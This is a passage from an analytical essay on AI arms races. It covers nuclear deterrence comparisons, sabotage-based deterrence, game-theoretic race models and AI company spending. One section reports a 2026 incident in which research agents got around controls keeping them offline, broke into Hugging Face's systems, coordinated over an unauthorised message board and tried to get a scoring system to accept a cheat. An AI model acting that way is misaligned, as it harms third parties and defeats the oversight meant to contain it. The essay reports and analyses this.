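0.05 × C^n
```

The leader starts at 1.2 and the follower at 1. If n is 1, both grow by the same percentage and the leader stays 20 percent ahead. If n is 2, the lead grows quickly.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
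| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

No real project could follow this curve for long, because it reaches infinity before month 17. If n is below 1, perhaps because the easy discoveries run out, the percentage lead shrinks. Nobody knows the value of n for AI research. A follower can also copy or steal the leader's work, and Delaney thinks a follower that stays close behind is unlikely to lose its independence.

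*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state considers a first strike that would succeed with probability π and bring a prize worth V. The strike costs I, and if it fails, retaliation costs D. Striking is worthwhile only if

```
V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π
```

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above 122, while one with a 10 percent chance requires a prize above 9,100. A secure second strike and a more destructive war both make waiting more attractive.

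In the paper's AI race, waiting offers no such safety. A leader that keeps control of its system dominates the state that waited, and if it loses control, the disaster reaches that state too. Because a state can't avoid disaster by holding back, the prospect of one does little to discourage racing. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, this first-mover advantage similarly turns a stalemate into a race. The reasoning is sound if the loser keeps almost nothing, which is the paper's assumption and the main point in dispute.

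### Why a state might be behind and still safe

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race could still deter the winner. He thinks the theory of the nuclear revolution would still hold. To dominate such a state, a rival with superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every field) would have to destroy its nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them in flight. Otherwise an invasion would be too dangerous, and the weaker state could respond to threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war.

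Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's. Without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally it would be almost helpless, but with nuclear weapons it is quite secure against invasion. The United States has also failed to make it stop developing them. If greater wealth and thousands more warheads give the United States so little control over North Korea, better AI might not give it much more.

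This argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a country that has them. So his argument doesn't show that most countries would be safe if they fell behind in AI.

### What a disarming attack would require

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued that AI would help an attacker with almost every part of a disarming strike, but probably not enough to make the strike reliable.

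An attacker trying to destroy a rival's missile submarines would have to find all of them at once in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mainly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes, and it could direct underwater drones. The defender could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines to create false targets, or keep its boats in protected waters near home. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could hide their submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

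According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. At 100 kilotons each, they would total about 43 equivalent megatons, less than a quarter of what McNamara's standard required, but they could still hit dozens of cities.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. An AI trained on photographs of military parades could search satellite images for them. The attacker would then bombard the area where each truck might be. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, a truck that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes ten minutes, the area is only about 140 square kilometres.

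AI can shorten the delay before an attacker fires at a mobile launcher, but the launcher keeps moving during the missile's flight, so the attacker would also need a way to redirect the missile. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in when the missile arrives. The defender can also use nets, tunnels and dummy launchers, none of which requires advanced AI.

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. Governments can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks (air-gapping), and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. An AI would have to get malicious software across the air gap, keep it hidden, and rely on it to work the first time, since a test on the real system could look like the start of a war.

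Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, but thinks such an attack may mainly give the attacker more time to find submarines and trucks.

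An AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's commanders would defeat air-gapping, and Fearon admits he has no answer to that. But he objects to assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He says that if such powers were coming, racing to get them would make little sense, because no one could safely trust even their own government with them.

All parts of the attack would also have to succeed together. Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers and submarines, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, the attacker would need a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one. Nobody could rehearse such an attack against a real opponent, so a president would have to trust the AI's estimate.

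A president who wanted to limit damage might settle for less than the ability to launch a disarming strike, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A smaller lead in AI could therefore still provide some bargaining power, but the critics of nuclear superiority doubt this, as they did for warheads.

### Whether the defender has time

Countermeasures work only if the defender can afford them and build them in time. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a state far behind in AI could not. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then afford radar and laser satellites to find submarines and trucks, drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop surviving missiles.

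He illustrates the effect with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. The defence loses the competition at those prices, but wins if AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000.

But that example needs a hundredfold reduction, because a tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. Even a tenfold reduction would be hard, judging by the financial accounts of the two rocket companies Pimpale examines. Research and overheads make up roughly half to two thirds of their spending, so eliminating both would cut total costs by a factor of two or three. The remaining savings would have to come from cheaper components and production. Pimpale expects some, because research and testing account for much of the price of components.

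An orbital defence also needs many more interceptors than there are missiles to stop, because at any moment most interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At that rate, 50,000 interceptors could stop about 31 such missiles launched together from one place, a tenth of what China's new silo fields could hold. Such a defence might deal with the few missiles that survived a first strike, which is the role Pimpale gives it, but it could not replace the first strike.

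Speed may matter more than cost. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast a threatened state can adapt. A state would see its rival filling the oceans with sensors or building an orbital shield, and would probably have years to respond. But it might not notice that the rival had become much better at analysing satellite images it already collected, which could make the state's mobile missiles vulnerable.

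AI can also help with hiding. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that AI could insert false images into satellite feeds, or direct drones that imitate a submarine's signature. The institute expects leads in the contest between hiding and finding to be short and hard to judge. If so, a country that thought it had an opening might not be confident enough to attack.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Fearon's and Pimpale's. It argues that nuclear weapons give a state time, but this helps only if the state can use it to improve its forces. China has its own AI industry and could probably do so. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, so the post predicts that it will be more vulnerable than China, and the smaller nuclear states more vulnerable still. If this is right, a state can safely be behind, but how far depends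 on how quickly the leader turns AI into weapons.

Fearon has the better argument if progress is gradual. The attacker has to build a lot of equipment and cannot test the whole plan, while many of the defender's remedies are cheap. The Cold War precedents are much less reassuring if AI compresses decades of weapons research into a year or two, because no nuclear state has had to adapt that fast.

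Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the race looks unattractive whether or not nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, the winner will not rule the world. If it doesn't, every country is in danger, because states will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. This is a good reason for governments to want an agreement. A government that can't get one may still race, since it could think that being first in a dangerous world is better than being second.

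### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed another answer, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that feared a rival's bid for superintelligence would threaten to sabotage the project. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, then escalate to overt cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. If each side expected this, neither would try to dominate the other.

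The threat to attack a rival's data centres is meant to work whether or not the rival could control a superintelligence it built, since one that escaped control would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a capable state would not let a rival turn its lead into an insurmountable advantage. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the proposal, concedes that a strategic monopoly would probably require undermining nuclear deterrence, which it calls "a high bar". The more confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive, the less reason it has to risk a war by attacking data centres.

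Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the obvious trigger of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is a clear event, whereas an AI project grows gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists a clearly communicated red line among the conditions for deterrence. The usual candidate for that line is the point when AI begins to improve itself, but a company could pass it in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack.

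Delaney collects replies to these objections from the published debate, including Hendrycks and Khoja's, and adds some of his own. One reply is that deterrence can work without an exact line. Russia doesn't know precisely which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft, but the possibility still restrains it. Another is that a state could start with small attacks, which would show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate. These replies are plausible for a rivalry that develops over years, but weaker if the dangerous stage lasts a few months, because a warning would use up much of that time.

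A state also has to know what its rival is doing, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues is difficult. In 1949, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute points out that superintelligence is unlikely to leave a similar trace. Defenders of MAIM reply that China could spy on American companies, whose security is probably too weak to stop it, and that self-improving AI would probably take long enough to develop for spies to notice.

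*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that a strategy relying on weak security would still need AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other private groups, but not so secure that rival governments could no longer watch or sabotage the projects. It's unclear whether any level of security would meet both conditions.

Sabotage might also delay a project only briefly. The leading country could move its computers underground or spread the training over many sites. If the first attack delayed the project by six months, and better protection meant that each later attack caused half the delay of the one before, the total delay would never exceed a year. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

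AI development currently depends on large, concentrated computing centres. Protecting them from sabotage would take time and money, and a rival could catch up in the meantime. An attacker could also claim to have hidden malicious code in a model, which might make the model's owner afraid to use it for military work. Sabotage could therefore reduce the value of a lead even if it didn't stop the project.

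Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are personal guesses, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect the whole arrangement to fail.

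If MAIM did work, it would limit how far one country could get ahead more than how capable AI systems could become. The United States and China could both build much stronger systems as long as they advanced together and neither seemed about to dominate the other. MAIM would cap capability only if governments were also willing to attack because they feared a rival would lose control of its system.

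*Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. That seems right as long as data centres are easy to find and damage. But each government would also want better cyberattack tools, better defences for its own projects and better intelligence about its rival's, and advanced AI helps with all three. A government that thought it could soon secure its project against sabotage would have a new reason to hurry.

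### Would narrower tools be enough?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people can get most of what they want from AI without building superintelligence. He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, the ability to handle almost any task, and autonomy. Developers could instead build tools that lack at least one of these and stay under human control. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures very well but has no general ability or autonomy.

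Tools of this kind would meet many of the needs covered by the third yardstick. They could also help with defence by finding software flaws or speeding up vaccine development. They may not be enough for research on dangerous systems, because researchers may have to examine a general, autonomous system to learn how one behaves. That could justify building a few such systems in secure laboratories, but it does little to justify a race to build the most powerful one.

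The usual objection is that a state needs a lead to be safe. Narrow AI tools are enough while every country relies on them, but if a rival had superintelligence that could design weapons, a country with only narrow tools might lose its ability to retaliate and could notice too late to catch up.

Aguirre answers that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the country that built one first would not gain its power. This is a strong reply if superintelligence can't be controlled, because the leading country would then be in as much danger as everyone else. It is weaker if governments think their own engineers might find a way to control it, since even a modest chance of a rival doing so could frighten them into racing.

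A government would therefore find it easier to settle for tools if it could check that its rivals had done the same. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that this is difficult because military and civilian AI are often almost identical, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards that would make the two easier to tell apart, such as distinct hardware for military systems. Such standards would help a government see what AI a rival's armed forces were using, but not whether a civilian company was close to building a superintelligence.

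## The case that an AI race overshoots

The pressures that enlarged the nuclear arsenals have counterparts in AI. AI companies measure their models against their rivals' latest ones, much as nuclear planners counted the other side's weapons as targets. Chip makers and investors gain from large orders, as the armed services and arms manufacturers did. Outsiders rarely know how far a company's research has progressed, so its competitors have reason to assume it is further ahead than it has announced.

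### A requirement that moves with the rival

A country that targets its rival's missiles has more targets to cover each time the rival builds more. An AI company is in a similar position if customers and investors favour whoever has the best model. It has to beat its rivals' latest release, even if last year's model already did everything most customers wanted.

Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each needs its new model to be 10 percent better than the other's. No pair of models can satisfy both companies. After 20 releases, the newest model is 6.7 times as capable as the first, and neither company has a reason to stop.

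*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) offers an economic reason for spending heavily on the AI race. If each improvement in a model's skill raises earnings by more than the one before, a company often does best to invest everything it can afford. Companies then overinvest just to stay ahead. This result depends on earnings growing that way. If the second-best model sold nearly as well at half the price, a company could sensibly stop sooner.

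### Who gains from building more

In the Soviet Union, the ministries that built missiles also strongly influenced how many the country bought. Suppliers and buyers overlap in the AI industry too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a single company can be an infrastructure provider, a model developer, an investor and a competitor of its own customers. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells a rival model. If Anthropic trains a larger model, Google gains as a shareholder and a supplier, even if it then has to train a larger model of its own.

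Chip makers can sell to most of the competitors in an AI race, so they don't need to care who wins. Lockheed had only one superpower as a customer for its missiles, and a company that could have sold to both would have had even more to gain from the arms race.

The comparison is weaker on funding. The Air Force asked for taxpayers' money, while AI companies mostly spend their own and their investors' money, which they lose if nobody buys what they build. That should make them careful, unless they are more afraid of spending too little than too much.

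### The fear of investing too little

Several executives have said they would rather spend too much on AI than too little. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. In September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in doing too little. Both men had a motive to say this because they were defending enormous spending, but their companies have also spent the money.

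Their reasoning resembles McNamara's rule of preparing for the worst plausible case. A company that doesn't know how much computing power it will need should keep building until

```
chance of needing more = cost of an idle unit / (cost of an idle unit + cost of a missing unit)
```

If a missing data centre costs four times as much as an idle one, the right-hand side is one fifth. The company should build enough for all but the highest fifth of its forecasts, which means it will have more than it needs four times out of five. Pichai added that the infrastructure would be useful even if Alphabet had overinvested. That lowers the cost of an idle data centre, which by the same formula justifies building more of them.

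A company that follows this rule is behaving sensibly, but several sensible companies can together build far too much. Suppose three companies compete for a market that needs 100 data centres, and one of them will win the whole market. Each data centre costs 1 to build and earns the winner 4. A company with a one-in-three chance of winning spends 100 to build 100 data centres and expects to earn 133. All three therefore build, and 200 of the 300 data centres end up without the customers they were built for.

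Spending plans have risen quickly. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress* put the 2026 AI investment plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at roughly $700 billion. Google alone planned to spend $185 billion, more than its 2025 cash flow of $165 billion. Its parent company, Alphabet, began 2025 planning to spend about $75 billion that year, then raised the figure to between $91 billion and $93 billion.

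*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as wanting a factory that could produce "a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". Such a factory would add 52 gigawatts a year, roughly a tenth of average American electricity use.

These sums are evidence that companies fear falling behind, but they don't prove that anyone has built too much. Whether anyone has depends on how people use what the companies build.

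### Capability that nobody can use yet

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Suppose more companies use them every year, but the share that profit from them doesn't grow. If AI improved quickly over the same period, some of the improvement may have exceeded what customers could use.

Flat figures would fit the claim of overshoot without establishing it, because they could have other explanations. Companies may need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. They may also find that AI still isn't good enough for the tasks that matter most to them, which would be a shortage of capability. And the companies that already profited from AI could be making more from it than before.

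*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) suggests why extra capability might go to waste. AI can do more and more work cheaply, but people still have to check the work, and their time is limited. The first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which someone can check in seconds. The output of an agent that works for days on a complicated problem is much harder to check.

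If an AI agent writes 1,000 changes to a company's software in a day and the staff can check 100, the other 900 are useless unless the company accepts them unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to do that, because they keep the profit while other people bear part of the risk. Capability beyond what people can supervise would then cause harm as well as waste money.

### Cutting safety to win

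Many later models of an AI race build on or respond to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

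A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n if there are n teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

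```
s × e / μ = 1 / n,    so    s = μ / (e × n)
```

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The table shows the results when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 percent |

More information makes the race more dangerous. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the second team allows. With two teams and full enmity, the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

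This model predicts that rivalry makes the winner too careless about safety, but it gives no reason to expect excess capability, because teams can't choose how capable their AI systems are. If the model also assumed that teams move money from safety research to making their systems more capable, it would predict some of both.

### When the catastrophe drops out of the choice

Holding back can't protect a state from a disaster that would strike everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues with simple algebra that even the prospect of a much worse disaster wouldn't make the competitors more cautious.

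Two states can deploy an AI worth V. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise costs each of them D. The state that deploys first (the leader) pays I to do so, and the follower receives a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

```
leader   = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D
```

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π) × D, is in both lines. To find out whether leading is better than following, a state subtracts the second line from the first, and this cost disappears. If S is less than a half, leading is better whenever

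```
V > I / ((1 − 2S) × π)
```

For example, suppose the follower gains nothing from the AI, deployment costs the leader 10, and the AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs each state 1,000. Leading beats following if the AI is worth more than 12.5. But because of the risk of disaster, deploying it has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 262.5. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the AI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each state would rather lead.

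If the loss from a disaster were 2,000 instead, the lower figure would stay at 12.5 and the upper one would rise to 512.5. A worse disaster widens the range of values over which deployment is a bad idea, but it doesn't make either state less eager to go first.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to race. If it thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first lowers its expected loss from disaster by 100. In this example that is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would race even if the AI itself were worth nothing to it. This reason would be stronger the more the state feared a disaster.

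The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following. If neither state deployed the AI, both would get 0, which is much better than losing 130. A state confident that its rival would wait should therefore wait too. The paper assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead. It contrasts this with a RAND model in which the states haven't started racing and both can hold back. The result therefore shows how fear can keep a dangerous race going, without proving that the race can't stop.

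The paper also predicts haste more than excess capability, because the states it describes choose when to deploy an AI but not how powerful to make it. Waiting gives them time to make the AI safer.

### How far rivals push the technology

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how powerful their technology becomes. Each firm keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop for good. Developing more powerful technology raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped. A firm continues as long as the next improvement raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds.

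In one example, the next improvement always adds 30 percent to a firm's profits, and the risk of disaster starts at 20 percent per unit of progress and grows. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop after 1 unit of progress. If they compete for market share, an improvement also takes customers from the rival, so two equal firms can each gain 80 percent instead of 30. They then continue for at least 1.9 units and possibly 3.5. The chance of a disaster rises from 22 percent to between 44 and 78 percent.

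This is more capability than the firms themselves would want if they weren't competing for customers. Danger also has a different effect in this model than in the suicide region. If the risk starts at 40 percent instead of 20, the most the firms can build falls from 3.5 units to 1.7. A firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and stop too, which makes a disaster less likely, whereas waiting in the suicide region doesn't reduce the risk.

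However, if each firm would be slow to notice that the other had stopped, both may keep going until a disaster is certain. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race became more dangerous when teams knew how close their rivals were. The firms here learn instead whether a rival has stopped, which makes it easier for them to stop too.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit the model well, although a company gives up nothing by promising to stop if everyone else does.

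*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, measures excess as the gap between the most capable AI and the level that safety research can handle. In its model, safety improves at a steady rate, but more slowly than companies can improve their AI, so the gap keeps growing if they race. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, and keeping pace with safety is the only one when the risk is high. At risk levels in between, either can happen. Keeping pace becomes harder if companies can hide what they have built.

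A yearly risk that the companies would accept can still be a high risk to everyone else. Suppose racing together raises each company's profits by 8 percent a year, and safety improves half as fast as the companies can improve their AI. By the paper's formula, both companies would rather race than keep pace with safety as long as the risk of disaster is below 4 percent a year. Over 20 years, a 4 percent yearly risk adds up to a 55 percent chance of disaster. The companies would accept that risk even if they cooperated perfectly, because they count only their own profits as lost in a disaster.

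### How much faster a race might go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much a race speeds up AI development. In its scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much of their computing power goes to research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

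Gan took the first pair of figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the competition until companies would choose that speed. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model rather than a finding. The model implies that if companies are willing to go that fast, they must care a great deal about beating one another, because impatience and the risk they impose on others explain only a small part of their speed.

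The common rule is also stricter than it sounds. Computing power in the model doubles every six months, so a company that halves the share of computing power it uses for research, from 50 to 25 percent, finishes only about four months later. By Gan's formula, stretching the period to 69 months would mean cutting that share to about 0.06 percent, which is nearly a pause.

Both paths end with equally powerful AI, so this model also predicts haste and too little safety. It suggests that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race. The accord requires safety audits but doesn't limit how fast each company develops AI.

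### A race that defeats its own purpose

Unlike companies, governments race more for military power than for market share. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues that they make the race a mistake.

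If superintelligence would leave China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid provoking an attack if China thought it might still win the race, but the race would then have to be close, leaving no time to spare for safety. To give a decisive advantage, the AI would also have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, which would make it especially hard to control. Even if the Americans did control it, the few people in charge could use it against American democracy.

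Katzke and Futerman therefore think that each government would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should hold back too if

```
10 × p > 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p)
```

This is true when p is above one ninth, so even a little trust is enough. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of 2 given to winning the race alone. If that value were 9, a government would need to think its rival was more likely than not to hold back. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did.

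Another of their examples shows why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will race. It would hold back only if the dangers of war and of tyranny at home added more than 10 percentage points to the risk of racing.

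The argument is effective against people who think superintelligence would make its owner dominant and would be fairly safe to build, because what makes it so powerful also makes it dangerous. It has less force against a government that expects steady progress and wants to stay slightly ahead, a goal that Katzke and Futerman say doesn't require a race to superintelligence. They are more optimistic about inspections than Vaynman and Volpe because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That may not be true if the project is inside a company that also sells chatbots.

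*The Manhattan Trap* describes a race that produces more capability than safety requires, since both countries would be safer if neither had superintelligence. The extra capability is still usable, and governments race because they expect superintelligence to be extremely useful.

### Capability that acts without an order

A surplus warhead costs money and can cause an accident or fall into the wrong hands, but someone normally has to order its use. An AI model stored on a disk is just as inert, but a running agent can take steps nobody asked for.

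In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a research model, used only inside the company, that was running with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of its assigned tasks.

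OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices investigating an attack by AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. The agents had found a way to cheat on a test and were trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

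The incident shows that capability beyond what customers demand can still be dangerous, since the model had no customers. AI companies run their most powerful models themselves before selling them, so a capability can be in use before anyone has asked to buy it. Running many copies adds to the danger. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting something harmful, there would be a 70 percent chance that at least one would do so. These agents could also communicate, so one agent's discovery could spread to the rest.

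The incident is better evidence of haste than of too much capability. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A more careful company might have tested the same model without harming anyone.

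Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the weeks when the company could have acted on the warnings.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a "warning shot" like this one won't slow the race unless it changes what the winner gains or what a careless company loses. OpenAI did pause some of its training afterwards, although its rivals were free to continue.

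## The case that an AI race does not overshoot

AI companies may be building more because they are selling more. About 100 million people pay to use ChatGPT, whereas no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If demand is driving the companies' spending, that spending looks more like the growth of any industry with a popular product than like the nuclear build-up.

Sales are only a partial answer to the charge that an AI race overshoots, though. They are evidence that people have a use for the AI, but not that a country needs it to resist coercion or that anyone can supervise it. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic itself warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems.

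### What customers pay for

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $16.96 billion. About 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based charges, so the growth mostly reflects use of the models. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier.

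OpenAI is private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from unnamed sources. One put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). According to figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI's 100 million paying customers are 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, which implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users.

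OpenAI's growth then stalled. At the end of November, its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its own forecast. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) attributes these figures to people familiar with the matter, who mostly blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. Such leaks can be badly wrong; in October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier reports that had put the figure at about $70 billion.

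The table compares the two companies in the third quarter. They calculate revenue differently, so small differences between them mean little.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47 percent | nearly 50 percent |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | $2.09 |
| Long-term commitments, mostly for computing | $895 billion | about $750 billion |
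| Source of the quarterly figures | company filing, unaudited | press reports, unnamed sources |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that Anthropic's total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments.

The best evidence that demand is driving Anthropic's growth is that its computing costs have fallen relative to its revenue. In the first half of 2025, it spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, twice its revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion, or 55 percent of revenue. The filing's nine-month totals imply about 58 percent in the third quarter. Buying computing power only to keep up with OpenAI could explain the increase in spending, but not the faster growth in revenue.

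### Whether the demand is real

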